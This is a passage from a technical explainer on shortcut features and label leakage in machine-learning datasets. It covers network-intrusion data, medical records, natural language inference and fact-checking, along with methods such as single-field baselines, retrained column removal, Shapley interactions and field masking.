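| CIDDS-002 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 93.7% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 91.8% | 86.6% | 99.1% |
| CIC-DDoS2019 | 91.7% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 89.7% | 87.0% | 93.3% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, infiltration 1 | 55.2% | 53.7% | 79.1% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, infiltration 2 | 63.7% | 80.8% | 36.2% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 75.7% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| CIC-DoS2017 | 71.6% | 63.8% | 100% |
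| CIDDS-001 | 71.2% | 67.6% | 81.4% |
| CTU-13 | 70.6% | 64.9% | 90.0% |
| ISCX-IDS2012 | 66.3% | 96.4% | 34.0% |

The tenth dataset, NSL-KDD, has the service name instead of the port. A forest given only that feature scored 75.4% on the dataset's official test set and 90.0% on a random split. D'hooge and colleagues summarise their results as 70 to 100% accuracy, though ISCX-IDS2012 as a whole and several subsets fall below that range. By the formula, 91.8% on CIC-IDS2017 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.84 between the ports of attacks and benign flows. Training on 20% of the flows and testing on the rest lowered the scores only slightly, so a classifier needs few examples to learn the pattern.

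The scores depend largely on how many different ports the attacks use. The simulated users in these datasets contact a small number of services, whereas a port scan tries many ports, so almost any unusual port indicates an attack. The attacks in CIDDS-002 are port scans. In CTU-13, a set of botnet recordings, the port was most predictive in scenarios where the botnet scanned ports, with a score of 99.2% in one of them.

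The forests did poorly where attacks and ordinary traffic went to the same ports. In the two infiltration subsets, five ports accounted for 75% and 66% of the flows, and both classes used them about equally often. Accuracy was 57.9% in one part of ISCX-IDS2012, where a botnet flooded a web server. Of the 32,183 attack flows, 32,034 went to port 80, which the simulated users also used to browse the web.

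Almost all the attacks in CIC-DoS2017 went to port 80, and the forest correctly classified about 43% of benign flows because they went to other ports. For a total variation distance of 0.43, the formula gives an accuracy of 71.5%, close to the 71.6% that D'hooge and colleagues measured.

D'hooge and colleagues describe the result as a paradox for anyone who publishes such data. If a dataset's makers spread attacks and benign traffic across ports in the same proportions, the port predicts no better than guessing and they could have left it out. Otherwise, the port produces excellent but meaningless scores. The researchers therefore recommend omitting it from future datasets, but that conclusion depends on whether a port can ever be legitimate evidence of an attack.

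D'hooge and colleagues used forests rather than neural networks because a tree can split the range of ports wherever the classes change. They expected that neural networks could learn the same distribution with more computation, but did not train any. A forest's ability to reach 91.8% from the port alone shows that the port contains information about the class, regardless of which type of model is used. They also state that any model that includes the port will learn this relationship, but their experiment cannot establish this because the forests had no other features to learn from.

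Models trained on the other metadata fields reached similar scores. The source address often gave a perfect model, the destination address gave 60% to over 99%, and time fields gave about 70% on UNSW-NB15 and at least 85% on the other datasets. D'hooge and colleagues also found published detectors whose designers had dropped the addresses but added features computed from flows grouped by address. Each machine in these datasets is usually either an attacker or a victim throughout, so such features can indirectly encode the address.

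### A source port that reveals a virtual machine

D'hooge and colleagues reached 60% to over 90% accuracy using the source port alone. This is surprising because the operating system picks that number, and it has nothing to do with the flow's purpose. In *ENCODE*, Cao, Blaise and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation for the CTU-13 dataset. Its makers ran the malware on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) with Windows XP, which by default takes its temporary ports from the range 1025 to 5000.

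Cao and colleagues plotted the source ports of both classes. A large portion of the malicious flows used ports below 6000, and the three most common were 2077, 1025 and 2079, all within the Windows XP range. A model given the source port can therefore learn to recognise flows from the virtual machines instead of attacks. The same malware on another system would use other source ports. The default range on the Linux computer that D'hooge and colleagues checked was 32768 to 60999, so a rule that flags ports below 5000 would miss every attack from that computer.

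The evidence is that the plotted ports match the default range. Cao and colleagues did not run the malware on a second operating system to confirm the cause, but they left both ports out of their own detector.

### Screening fields without training a classifier

Wang and colleagues built their statistical screening tool, BiasSeeker, to narrow down the hundreds of header fields that someone would otherwise have to inspect by hand. They applied it to 19 public datasets covering VPN traffic, malware and encrypted applications.

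BiasSeeker starts from mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing the field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. Fields with many values get high mutual information by chance, for the same reason that they flatter the accuracy formula. Wang and colleagues therefore use adjusted mutual information:

AMI = (I(X; Y) − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I]).

E[I] is the mutual information expected if field and label were paired at random, and H is entropy, which measures how uncertain a variable is. The result is about 0 for a field that predicts the label no better than chance, and it can reach 1.

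An AMI score is hard to convert into accuracy, and a field with a moderate score can still be a very useful shortcut. In a large sample with the four-port distributions above, the port would have an AMI of about 0.27, even though it allows 85% accuracy. Dividing by the larger entropy lowers the score of a field that has more values than there are labels, even if every value points clearly to one class.

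Addresses and ports ranked near the top for all three tasks. Wang and colleagues then used their knowledge of the protocols to sort the high-ranking fields into three categories. One is identifiers that leak the label. Another is "relative artifacts", such as TCP sequence numbers and timestamps. These can start from a large value specific to the host or session, so their leading digits often stay constant throughout a connection and can identify it. Replacing the raw timestamp with a relative time reduced the AMI most in the malware datasets.

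The third category, "task-agnostic fields", reflects conditions on the network. One such field is the TCP window size, the amount of data a machine is ready to receive. Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same applications on a stable 100 Mbps connection and on a slow, unreliable one. They measured how much each field's distribution changed by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.36 for the window size and 0.06 for packet length.

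They also set the addresses and ports to zero in the input of a decision tree and of NetMamba, a pre-trained neural network, on six datasets. Accuracy fell every time, by 0.8 to 10.9 percentage points. They report a consistent drop without the server name too, but in their own results, zeroing it slightly raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six datasets. A field's strong statistical link to the label was thus a poor predictor of how much accuracy a classifier would lose without that field.

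### Patient numbers and the timing of tests

In the KDD Cup 2008, a data-mining contest on detecting breast cancer, a patient's identification number strongly predicted whether they had cancer. The organisers supplied 117 numerical features for each suspicious spot in the X-ray images of 1,712 patients. Perlich, Melville and colleagues (2008), who won the contest, describe in *Breast Cancer Identification* how the share of patients with cancer varied with the identification number.

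| Patient number | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

With these rounded figures, the formula gives an accuracy of about 93% for a balanced set of patients, without using any X-rays. Perlich and colleagues drew the boundaries after looking at the labels, which could have exaggerated the pattern, but it also held in the contest's test data. They suspected that the organisers had merged records from institutions with different cancer rates. The organisers later explained that they had combined data from different time periods to obtain more cancer cases.

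The number's usefulness depended on the task. One task was to list as many patients as possible who were certainly healthy. Models without the number usually included a patient with cancer among the first 200 or so, while models with it listed about 1,100 patients before including one with cancer. The other task was to rank suspicious spots, and adding the number raised a linear model's score only from 0.0834 to 0.0882.

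Perlich and colleagues then tried the reverse, predicting the patient's number range from the 117 image features. They used only healthy spots, so that signs of cancer could not reveal the range. The AUROC was 0.865 for the lowest range and 0.75 for the highest, where 0.5 is chance. The images therefore carried information about where or when they were made, perhaps because of differences in equipment. This probably raised every contestant's score, including the scores of those who never looked at the patient number.

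Medical records also show when a doctor ordered a test, which can be informative whatever the result. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied such effects in 272 common laboratory tests and all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals in one year. They tested how well information such as the time of day and day of the week of each test predicted three-year survival.

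The timing of a test, unlike a patient number, partly reflects a doctor's judgement about the patient. It may remain predictive within the same hospital but not in another with different routines. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* uses control analyses to measure how much the pattern of testing contributes to its predictions.

### Classifying a sentence pair from one sentence

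Researchers have applied the same design to text by training a classifier on only part of the input, a method called a partial-input baseline. The best-known case is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer.

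In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone from SNLI, a large dataset based on photo captions. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied sources, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

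The clues came from how people wrote the sentences. For SNLI, paid workers read a caption and wrote one hypothesis each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. They often wrote a contradiction by adding a word such as "nobody" or by claiming that someone was sleeping. For entailment they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", and for neutral sentences they added a purpose or a cause. The example in their instructions also used general words for entailment, changing two dogs running through a field to animals outdoors. These words are part of the content rather than a metadata field, but they predict the label because they reflect how someone wrote the example.

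In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on the hypothesis alone for each of ten datasets. It clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six datasets and did no better on the other four. It scored 69.0% on SNLI. On one dataset converted from another language task, it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for a system that read both sentences (80.6%). Poliak and colleagues recommend reporting such a baseline alongside the full model's score. The same advice would suit intrusion detection, where a score of 95% on CIC-IDS2017 is less impressive given that the port alone gives 91.8%.

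The problem persists when language models replace human writers. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high accuracy for hypothesis-only classifiers on sentences written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns in their writing.

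Some benchmarks ask a system to find the step at which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in many steps, went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) applied the test to this task by trying to find the step from its position alone. On one benchmark, replaying the attempts confirmed a decisive step in only 11.1% of failures. In the rest, the label followed a convention, often marking the point where the agent gave up, so always choosing the last step could score well. Position was almost useless for finding the confirmed steps.

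### A predictive field may go unused

All these tests describe the data, so they don't show whether a model that is also given other fields uses the one in question. For example, a network could detect pacemakers in X-rays but apparently did not use them for its diagnosis.

Gururangan and colleagues tried to test whether full systems rely on clues in the hypothesis by dividing the test examples into those that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full systems scored 93.4% on the first group of SNLI examples and 72.7% on the second. They concluded that such systems rely heavily on these clues. The gap is consistent with that, but the second group may also be harder for other reasons, and the system's score on that group suggests that it was using the premise too.

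Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on the pre-trained language network RoBERTa. It scored 70% on SNLI when trained on one sentence of each pair and 91% when trained on both. They selected examples that simple models could solve and rewrote each premise to change the correct answer, without changing the hypothesis. A network that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong every time.

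The network trained on both sentences gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change. For changes from neutral to entailment, the figure was only 42%. The title's "they don't" is therefore a little too strong, and each percentage is rough because it comes from 50 examples. But the network clearly used the premise, even though it could have scored 70% without one.

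Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to ten datasets in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They replaced one part of an input, such as the premise, with the same part of a random example and counted how often a model changed its answer. They included only cases where the model had originally answered that the two parts were related in some way, because a random replacement should remove that relation.

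Models trained on MultiNLI changed only 47% to 82% of these answers, so they often ignored the premise. Models trained on reading comprehension changed more than 95%, even though partial-input models beat the simple baseline by 32 to 71 points on those datasets. A high partial-input score therefore did not predict whether the full model would use the shortcut. Low scores were more informative, because nearly all the full models were highly sensitive to both parts of the input when the partial-input model gained less than ten points. However, a model that merely detects words shared by the two sentences would also pass this check.

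*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) draws the same distinction for AI judges that assess agents' failures. It uses a partial-input baseline to establish that a cue exists, then moves the cue within the record without moving the error to see whether the judge's answer follows the cue.

### A low score does not clear a dataset

Two fields can determine the label together even when neither predicts it alone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis in SNLI, so that the pair of words determined the label.

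| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each label appears once in every row and every column, so neither word alone provides any information about the label. A model given both words can score 100% without using the meaning of either sentence.

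Feng and colleagues also found a milder case in the original SNLI. A network that read only the hypothesis scored 70.1%, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. With that one word, the network solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only network had got wrong. In one of them, the word was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The correct label was contradiction, which nobody could infer from the word and the hypothesis, but children in SNLI captions who face a camera are often smiling.

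Network data could contain the same kind of pattern. Suppose one machine sends attacks to port 80 and ordinary traffic to port 443, while a second machine does the reverse, all in equal amounts. The source address or the port alone gives 50% accuracy, but the two together identify every attack. The remedy in D'hooge and colleagues' paradox, equalising the classes' shares of each port, is therefore limited. It makes the port useless alone, but a classifier that uses the port with an address or a packet size may still find a shortcut.

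## Removing and combining columns, then retraining

Retrained removal measures how much performance a model loses without a given column by comparing a model trained on all the columns with a new one trained without that column. A single-field test can't measure this loss because it only shows how well a model can do with one column. The same procedure works for a group of columns, such as all addresses and ports. The most thorough version trains a separate model on every possible combination of columns.

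### Redundant and synergistic columns

Let v(S) be the test score of a model trained on the set of columns S. Two columns, A and B, give four combinations: both, A alone, B alone and neither. The model trained without either may use other columns that are never removed, or it may always predict the most common class. Removing A from the full set lowers the score by v(AB) − v(B), while adding A when B is absent raises it by v(A) − v(∅). These two numbers can differ greatly, as in these two invented datasets.

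| | Redundant columns | Synergistic columns |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither column | 70 | 70 |
| Score with A alone | 95 | 70 |
| Score with B alone | 95 | 70 |
| Score with both columns | 95 | 95 |
| Loss from deleting A | 0 | 25 |
| Shapley value of A | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Interaction of A and B | −25 | +25 |

In the redundant case, A might be the attacker's address and B the time of day. Either one is enough, so deleting one changes nothing, while deleting both lowers the score to 70. The synergistic case resembles the two machines that used ports 80 and 443 in opposite ways. Neither column helps alone, so deleting either one lowers the score by 25 points. Deleting one column at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that both columns in the redundant dataset are useless. In the synergistic dataset, the two losses would add up to 50 points, although the columns together contribute only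 25.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, avoids this double counting. It adds the columns one at a time in every possible order and averages what each column gains. For two columns,

Shapley value of A = ½[v(A) − v(∅)] + ½[v(AB) − v(B)].

In the redundant case, adding column A gains 25 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. In the synergistic case, the order is reversed. A's average gain over the two orders is 12.5 points in both cases, and the averages for A and B always add up to the total gain of 25. But a single average per column can't distinguish these cases from each other, or from one where each column independently adds 12.5 points.

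The interaction term distinguishes these cases:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

The interaction term is 95 − 95 − 95 + 70 = −25 for the redundant columns and 95 − 70 − 70 + 70 = +25 for the synergistic ones. If the columns contributed independently, it would be 95 − 82.5 − 82.5 + 70 = 0. But the term depends on the scale of the score. Two columns that each bring accuracy close to 100% will look redundant even if they help with different examples, because there is little room for a further gain.

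Testing every combination of n columns requires training 2ⁿ models, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for the 81 columns that Roy and Minu kept from the network dataset they audited. Researchers therefore usually test a few combinations of large groups of columns, and their conclusions depend on which combinations they choose.

### Speaker records in a fact-checking dataset

LIAR, a dataset of political statements, gives a real example of all four combinations. *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire* (Wang, 2017) collected 12,836 short statements that editors at the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-step scale from "pants on fire" to "true". The metadata include the speaker's name, job, state and party, and a "credit history" that counts how many of the speaker's statements received each of the five ratings below "true".

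Wang trained a convolutional network on text alone and hybrid networks on text plus metadata. On the test set, always choosing the most common rating was 20.8% accurate, the text network scored 27.0%, and a hybrid with all the metadata scored 27.4%. The hybrid's gain over the text network is about five of the 1,283 test statements, though Wang described it as significant. Hybrids with a single metadata field scored between 23.5% and 25.8%, less than the text network. A network can give an extra column zero weight, so these lower scores probably reflect difficulties in training the hybrids.

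Later networks used the credit history much more. In *To trust a LIAR*, Mifsud, Layfield and colleagues (2021) fed it to a small fully connected network, either alone or with the output that BERT, a language network, produced from the statement.

| Input | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither (most common rating) | 20.8% |
| Statement alone | 27.7% |
| Credit history alone | 44.6% |
| Both | 48.2% |

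Removing the history lowers the score by 20.5 points, and removing the statement lowers it by 3.6. The Shapley values are about 22.1 points for the history and 5.2 for the statement, and the interaction is −3.3, so the two inputs overlap slightly. Mifsud and colleagues also shuffled the statements among the training examples, which left the histories and ratings in place but made the text uninformative. The combined system still scored 45.4%.

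Part of the history's value may come from label leakage. Wang warns that the counts include the statement being judged, so anyone using them must first subtract that statement's rating. If a speaker has only one statement in the records and it was false, the history has a one under "false" and zeros elsewhere. If the statement was true, every count is zero. In both cases the history reveals the label, though one extra count hardly matters for a politician with hundreds of rated statements. Mifsud and colleagues describe dividing the counts by 200 to bring them into a suitable range, but do not mention subtracting the current rating. Removing the history and retraining can't separate this leakage from the legitimate value of a speaker's past record. That would require comparing models trained on the original and the corrected counts.

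Even with corrected counts, a model might classify a statement by its speaker's record rather than its content. Mifsud and colleagues selected 226 statements that were either true but made by frequent liars or false but made by mostly honest speakers. The network that used only the speaker's history classified two of them correctly. *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation* (2023) gives two more reasons to leave the metadata out. PolitiFact may check a speaker's controversial false statements but not the many uncontroversial true ones, which makes the speaker's record look worse than it should. New social media accounts also have no record at all.

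Xu and Kechadi (2024), in *LIAR2*, expanded the dataset to about 23,000 statements. They report results for each field alone and for all fields except one, which Papers With Code 2's *LIAR2* page reproduces. Test accuracy with all fields together was 70.2%.

| Field | Accuracy with this field alone | Accuracy with all the other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 32.0% | 71.8% |
| Speaker's name | 33.1% | 70.4% |
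| Credit history | 50.6% | 61.9% |
| Justification | 61.2% | 53.4% |

The justification is the fact-checkers' written explanation of their rating. A model would not have it for a new statement, so it is leakage even under the narrow definition. The speaker's name predicted the rating slightly better than the statement did, but removing the name did not make the model's predictions worse. The speaker's description, home state and credit history were still in the data and could largely replace it.

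Removing the statement raised accuracy by 1.6 points, or about 37 of the 2,296 test statements, a difference that could be due to chance. A system can evidently rate claims about as well from the remaining fields alone.

### Four sets of columns from a network of small devices

Roy and Minu ran a larger comparison on CyberFlowIoT, the existing dataset of 3.6 million connections that they audited. They divided its 81 usable columns into five groups: 55 describing a flow's behaviour (such as packet sizes and the gaps between packets), 12 describing the application and protocol, two ports, six host identifiers and six timestamps. They then trained models on four combinations of these groups.

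They compared a random forest, a neural network with three hidden layers, a linear classifier, and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. For each type of attack, they put 80% of the recording files in the training data and the rest in the test data. They split benign background traffic outside these files at random. They repeated everything with three random seeds, which changed the assignment of files. The scores are Macro-F1 in percent, with the standard deviation over the three runs.

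| Columns | LightGBM | Random forest | Neural network | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except timestamps (75) | 88.36 ± 6.42 | 89.11 ± 6.49 | 88.66 ± 6.42 | 89.86 ± 6.42 |
| Also without host identifiers (69) | 88.07 ± 6.50 | 89.09 ± 6.48 | 88.65 ± 6.43 | 89.33 ± 6.45 |
| Behaviour only (55) | 92.58 ± 8.18 | 92.59 ± 8.18 | 92.55 ± 8.18 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |
| Behaviour and timestamps (61) | 99.28 ± 0.42 | 97.37 ± 1.17 | 84.07 ± 13.03 | 90.62 ± 7.00 |

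Removing the host identifiers hardly changed any score. Removing the ports and application fields as well raised LightGBM's score by 4.5 points and the neural network's by 3.9, but both gains are smaller than the standard deviations of the scores. Roy and Minu emphasise this second step and conclude that ports and protocol fields also cause models to overfit to the test network. This is plausible, because a pattern that fits the training files may mislead a model about new ones.

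Most of that variation probably comes from which files were in the test set, since three families have the same standard deviation of 8.18. The gain could be real despite the large spread if it was similar in all three runs. The averages do not show whether it was, so comparing the feature sets within each run would be more informative.

The gain also depends on how the data are split. When Roy and Minu divided individual flows at random, removing the ports and application fields raised LightGBM's score by only 0.65 points, from 88.00% to 88.65%. The random split raised recall, the share of attacks that LightGBM caught, by 14 points for the 69-column set. But it also increased false alarms, at least in the behaviour-only set, where the share of alarms that were genuine fell from 86.78% to 73.44%. Macro-F1 combines both effects, so it did not show the inflated recall.

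Removing host identifiers may have had little effect because they were useless for this task, or because the ports and application fields carried the same information. Training a model on only behaviour and host identifiers would help to decide between these explanations. Roy and Minu left 28 combinations of the five groups untested, including this one.

### Why timestamps helped some models and not others

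Adding timestamps to the behaviour columns raised LightGBM's Macro-F1 to 99.28%. A decision tree can use timestamps to isolate the period when each attack type was recorded, then use behaviour to separate attacks from benign traffic in that period. Splitting the data by file did not prevent this, because each attack type's test files came from the same period as its training files.

The clearest evidence comes from ARP spoofing, an attack that redirects other machines' traffic through the attacker's computer. LightGBM caught 35.66% of these flows using behavioural features alone and 99.50% with timestamps added. The standard deviations were below half a percentage point, so the choice of test files can't explain this change. The random forest improved less, to 47.59%.

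The linear model's scores did not change, because one weight per timestamp cannot pick out several separate attack periods. The timestamp weights averaged about 0.26 in size, compared with up to 5.92 for the behaviour columns.

The neural network's average score fell by 8.5 points, mainly because its mean recall on denial-of-service attacks dropped from 99.89% to 72.52% over three runs. Given that mean and the standard deviation of 47.57, two runs must have caught nearly all the attacks and the third about 18%. The lower average score therefore reflects one failed run and is not evidence that neural networks resist timestamp shortcuts. The network did use the timestamps, since its recall on ARP spoofing rose from 35.52% to 65.72%.

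### An attack that disappears from the results

An overall score can improve while a model stops detecting one type of attack. In DNS beaconing, malware contacts its controller through messages that look like ordinary requests for a website's address. LightGBM, the random forest and the neural network each detected 27.78% of these flows with all 75 columns, but none with only the behavioural columns. Macro-F1 still rose, because beacons make up only 1,611 of the 741,907 attack flows.

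Beacons are small, normal-looking messages, and the recordings that contain them also include more than a million benign flows. Roy and Minu argue that a detector would have to examine many flows over time to recognise the repetition. They attribute the original 27.78% to memorising the attacker's address. But the behaviour-only set lacks ports and application fields as well as addresses, so any of these could have been responsible. The recall of models trained with only the host identifiers removed would narrow this down.

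The zero is more useful than the 27.78% to someone running a real network. If the earlier detections depended on the attacker's address, the models would have missed beacons from any other machine.

### A timestamp in the Kitsune dataset

Removing timestamps can have a much larger effect when few other columns remain. In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) trained an XGBoost detector on Kitsune, a collection of recorded attacks, using only the port, IP address and timestamp. The detector, which builds trees in sequence much like LightGBM, had a Macro-F1 of 0.984.

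The original Macro-F1 seemed too high for so few columns. SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values, ranked the timestamp as the most influential column. Kitsune joins recordings from separate sessions, one for each type of attack, so the timestamp identifies the session and therefore the attack. When Vela and Pellicer removed the timestamp and retrained, Macro-F1 fell to 0.662. They then added an automated check that fails if the training data contains an absolute timestamp.

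They found no such problem in UNSW-NB15, which also has time columns. This fits D'hooge and colleagues' finding that time fields were less predictive on UNSW-NB15 than on the other datasets.

The drop to 0.662 shows that the port and address could not replace the timestamp. But the lower score may still depend on shortcuts, because these two columns are also metadata and neither describes how a flow behaves. Vela and Pellicer nevertheless call the score an honest measure of how well the model generalises from traffic patterns.

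They later improved a detector that distinguishes seven classes of Kitsune traffic by adding three counts of each event's source activity over the previous 60 seconds: different ports contacted, different machines contacted, and events produced. Macro-F1 rose from 0.394 to 0.932. These counts are a sensible way to detect port scans, but the detector could also use them to identify the session. Events from the same minute have similar counts, and the 80/20 split did not keep those events together in either the training or the test set. Splitting by session would test this, but Kitsune has only one session per attack type, so some attacks would be missing from the training data.

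### Masking fields in encrypted traffic

Some classifiers take the raw bytes of packets as input rather than a table, so deleting a field would shift every byte after it. Experimenters can instead overwrite the field with random values in both the training and test data, then retrain. This is equivalent to deleting the field, because it no longer carries any information.

In *SoK*, a systematic review of encrypted-traffic classifiers, Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) ran 348 masking experiments of this kind on two pre-trained networks. ET-BERT treats traffic as a sequence of tokens, while YaTC arranges it in a grid that preserves the boundaries between packets. Each network had to distinguish ten classes of web traffic, so guessing would give about 10% accuracy. The researchers repeated the experiments on two datasets, with twelve ways of cutting the traffic into examples,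 such as single packets, whole flows or the first few packets of a session.

With all the data, ET-BERT averaged 96% accuracy and YaTC 90%. With addresses and ports randomised, the averages fell to 51% and 62%, though the losses varied greatly. On CipherSpectrum, a dataset that Wickramasinghe and colleagues recorded themselves, ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 96% to 10% when it was given the first bytes of each flow, but only from 99% to 79% when it was given single packets. Other header fields in the single packets could apparently replace much of the missing information.

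They then tested two kinds of replacement, session fields and timing fields, while keeping the addresses and ports randomised. Session fields, such as TCP sequence numbers, can link packets from the same connection. Timing fields include TCP timestamps and the window size. The table gives the average loss over the six ways of splitting the traffic that could put packets from one session in both the training and test data. The interaction is the sum of the separate losses minus the loss from masking both, which is equivalent to the earlier formula.

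| Dataset and network | Session fields masked | Timing fields masked | Both masked | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET, ET-BERT | 3.7 points | 8.5 points | 18.5 points | −6.3 |
| CSTNET, YaTC | 4.5 points | 5.2 points | 17.2 points | −7.5 |
| CipherSpectrum, ET-BERT | 7.3 points | 3.8 points | 10.3 points | +0.8 |
| CipherSpectrum, YaTC | 3.8 points | 1.5 points | 5.7 points | −0.3 |

On CSTNET, a public dataset of encrypted web traffic, the two kinds of field were partly redundant. When one was masked, the networks could still use the other, so the separate losses understate how much the networks gained from the two together. On CipherSpectrum, the two kinds were nearly independent, and the loss from masking both was about the sum of the separate losses.

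The joint mask also randomised the server name, which could explain some of the extra loss. This is unlikely when the network reads single packets, because the name normally appears only at the start of a connection. In that setting, ET-BERT lost 1 point on CSTNET with session fields masked, 3 points with timing fields masked and 14 points with both masked.

Masking only the server name lowered ET-BERT's score by about 1 point and YaTC's by about 6. Wickramasinghe and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much of the connection each network received. ET-BERT's input was 640 bytes long, usually too short to include the name, while YaTC's was 1,600 bytes. A small drop can therefore mean that the masked field was never in the model's input.

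They also used masking to test whether classifiers find patterns in the encrypted data. Given only the encrypted payload, ET-BERT averaged 12% and YaTC 30%. Replacing the payload with random bytes did not change these scores. When they replaced every encrypted byte with the same value, leaving only the length, YaTC's score rose to 39%. The networks evidently learned nothing from the encrypted bytes except how many there were, and YaTC did better without the noise, which is also why removing a column can raise a score.

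### Why deleting a column is not a cure

Deleting a column removes the most obvious form of a shortcut, but the correlation stays in the data if other columns act as proxies for the deleted one. For example, a network trained without IP addresses can still use sequence numbers to recognise the same connections. The retrained model may then score as well as the old one and fail in the same cases.

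*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) gives an extreme example from text classification. The ISOT corpus, a widely used fake-news dataset, contains 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from other publishers. Its subject column uses different names for the two classes, such as "worldnews" for real articles and "left-news" for fake ones. A classifier given only this column scored an F1 of 1.000. Another given only the titles and text scored 0.9935, so removing the subject column from a model trained on all three could lower F1 by at most 0.0065.

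Verma then searched the text for other clues and found the agency's name in 99.2% of real articles and almost no fake ones. About a fifth of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing the name and the duplicates lowered F1 to 0.9814. Verma next deleted the classifier's most heavily weighted words, including "said", "video" and "getty" (from picture credits), and retrained it.

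| Strongest words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

The two classes differ in house style throughout, so thousands of words act as weak proxies for the publisher. Some of the remaining score could in principle come from signs of truthfulness, but when Verma tried the classifiers on LIAR's political statements, they ranked false statements above true ones little better than chance. Testing fact-checking would require real and fake articles from the same publishers, so that style no longer predicts the label. Removing more words from this corpus would not have achieved that.

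Correlated columns must therefore be removed as a group. If three columns each identify the attacker, deleting one or two changes nothing, and only deleting all three shows how much the model gained from that information. In flow data, a group for host identity would include IP addresses, hardware addresses and any counts computed per address. A group for time would include start and end times, TCP timestamps and row numbers that follow recording order.

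The drop in score after deleting a group of columns measures their combined effect. If the group includes a legitimate field, such as a destination port that does indicate the attacked service, part of the drop may come from removing evidence the model should have kept. Adding the columns back one at a time can show which of them restores the score, although the result again depends on the order if the columns contain overlapping information.

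An experimenter can check whether a group is complete by training a model to predict the deleted column from the remaining ones. Perlich and colleagues did something similar when they predicted the range of a patient's number from images of healthy spots. With network data, the experimenter could try to predict the source machine from benign flows alone. If that works, the remaining columns still identify machines. The check can't cover a machine that sends only attacks, like 10.0.0.66 in the small table.

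## Altering a field in a trained model

In a test-only alteration, the experimenter changes a field in the test data and scores the existing model again, without retraining it. If f is the trained model, D the original test data and D′ the altered data, then

score drop = S(f, D) − S(f, D′),

where S can be accuracy, Macro-F1 or any other score. The same f appears in both terms, so, unlike Shah and colleagues' retrained networks, the model has no chance to learn a substitute for the field.

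### Ways to change a field

The result depends on what the experimenter replaces the field's values with. The simplest choice is to set them all to zero, but a network may respond to zero as a very small number rather than as missing data. Another choice is the column's mean, which can work for a duration but not for a port, since the mean of ports 22, 53, 80 and 443 is 149.5, which isn't a valid port.

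Shuffling redistributes the column's own values at random among the test examples. Each value is then genuine, but it no longer matches the label or the rest of its row. Leo Breiman proposed this method for random forests in 2001, and the resulting measure is called permutation importance. If L is the loss on one example, the importance of field j over N examples is

importance = (1/N) Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with field j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))].

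An experimenter can also shuffle a field's values only among similar examples, such as flows with about the same number of packets, so that the new value still fits the rest of the row. In a swap, the experimenter takes two versions of each example that differ in one field, such as the same flow sent from 10.0.0.5 and from 10.0.0.66, and counts how often the model's answer changes. This requires no correct labels.

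### How shuffling creates impossible rows

These four invented flows show how much the choice can matter. The byte counts include headers.

| Flow | Packets | Bytes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 74 | benign |
| B | 2 | 150 | benign |
| C | 14 | 18,100 | attack |
| D | 16 | 20,000 | attack |

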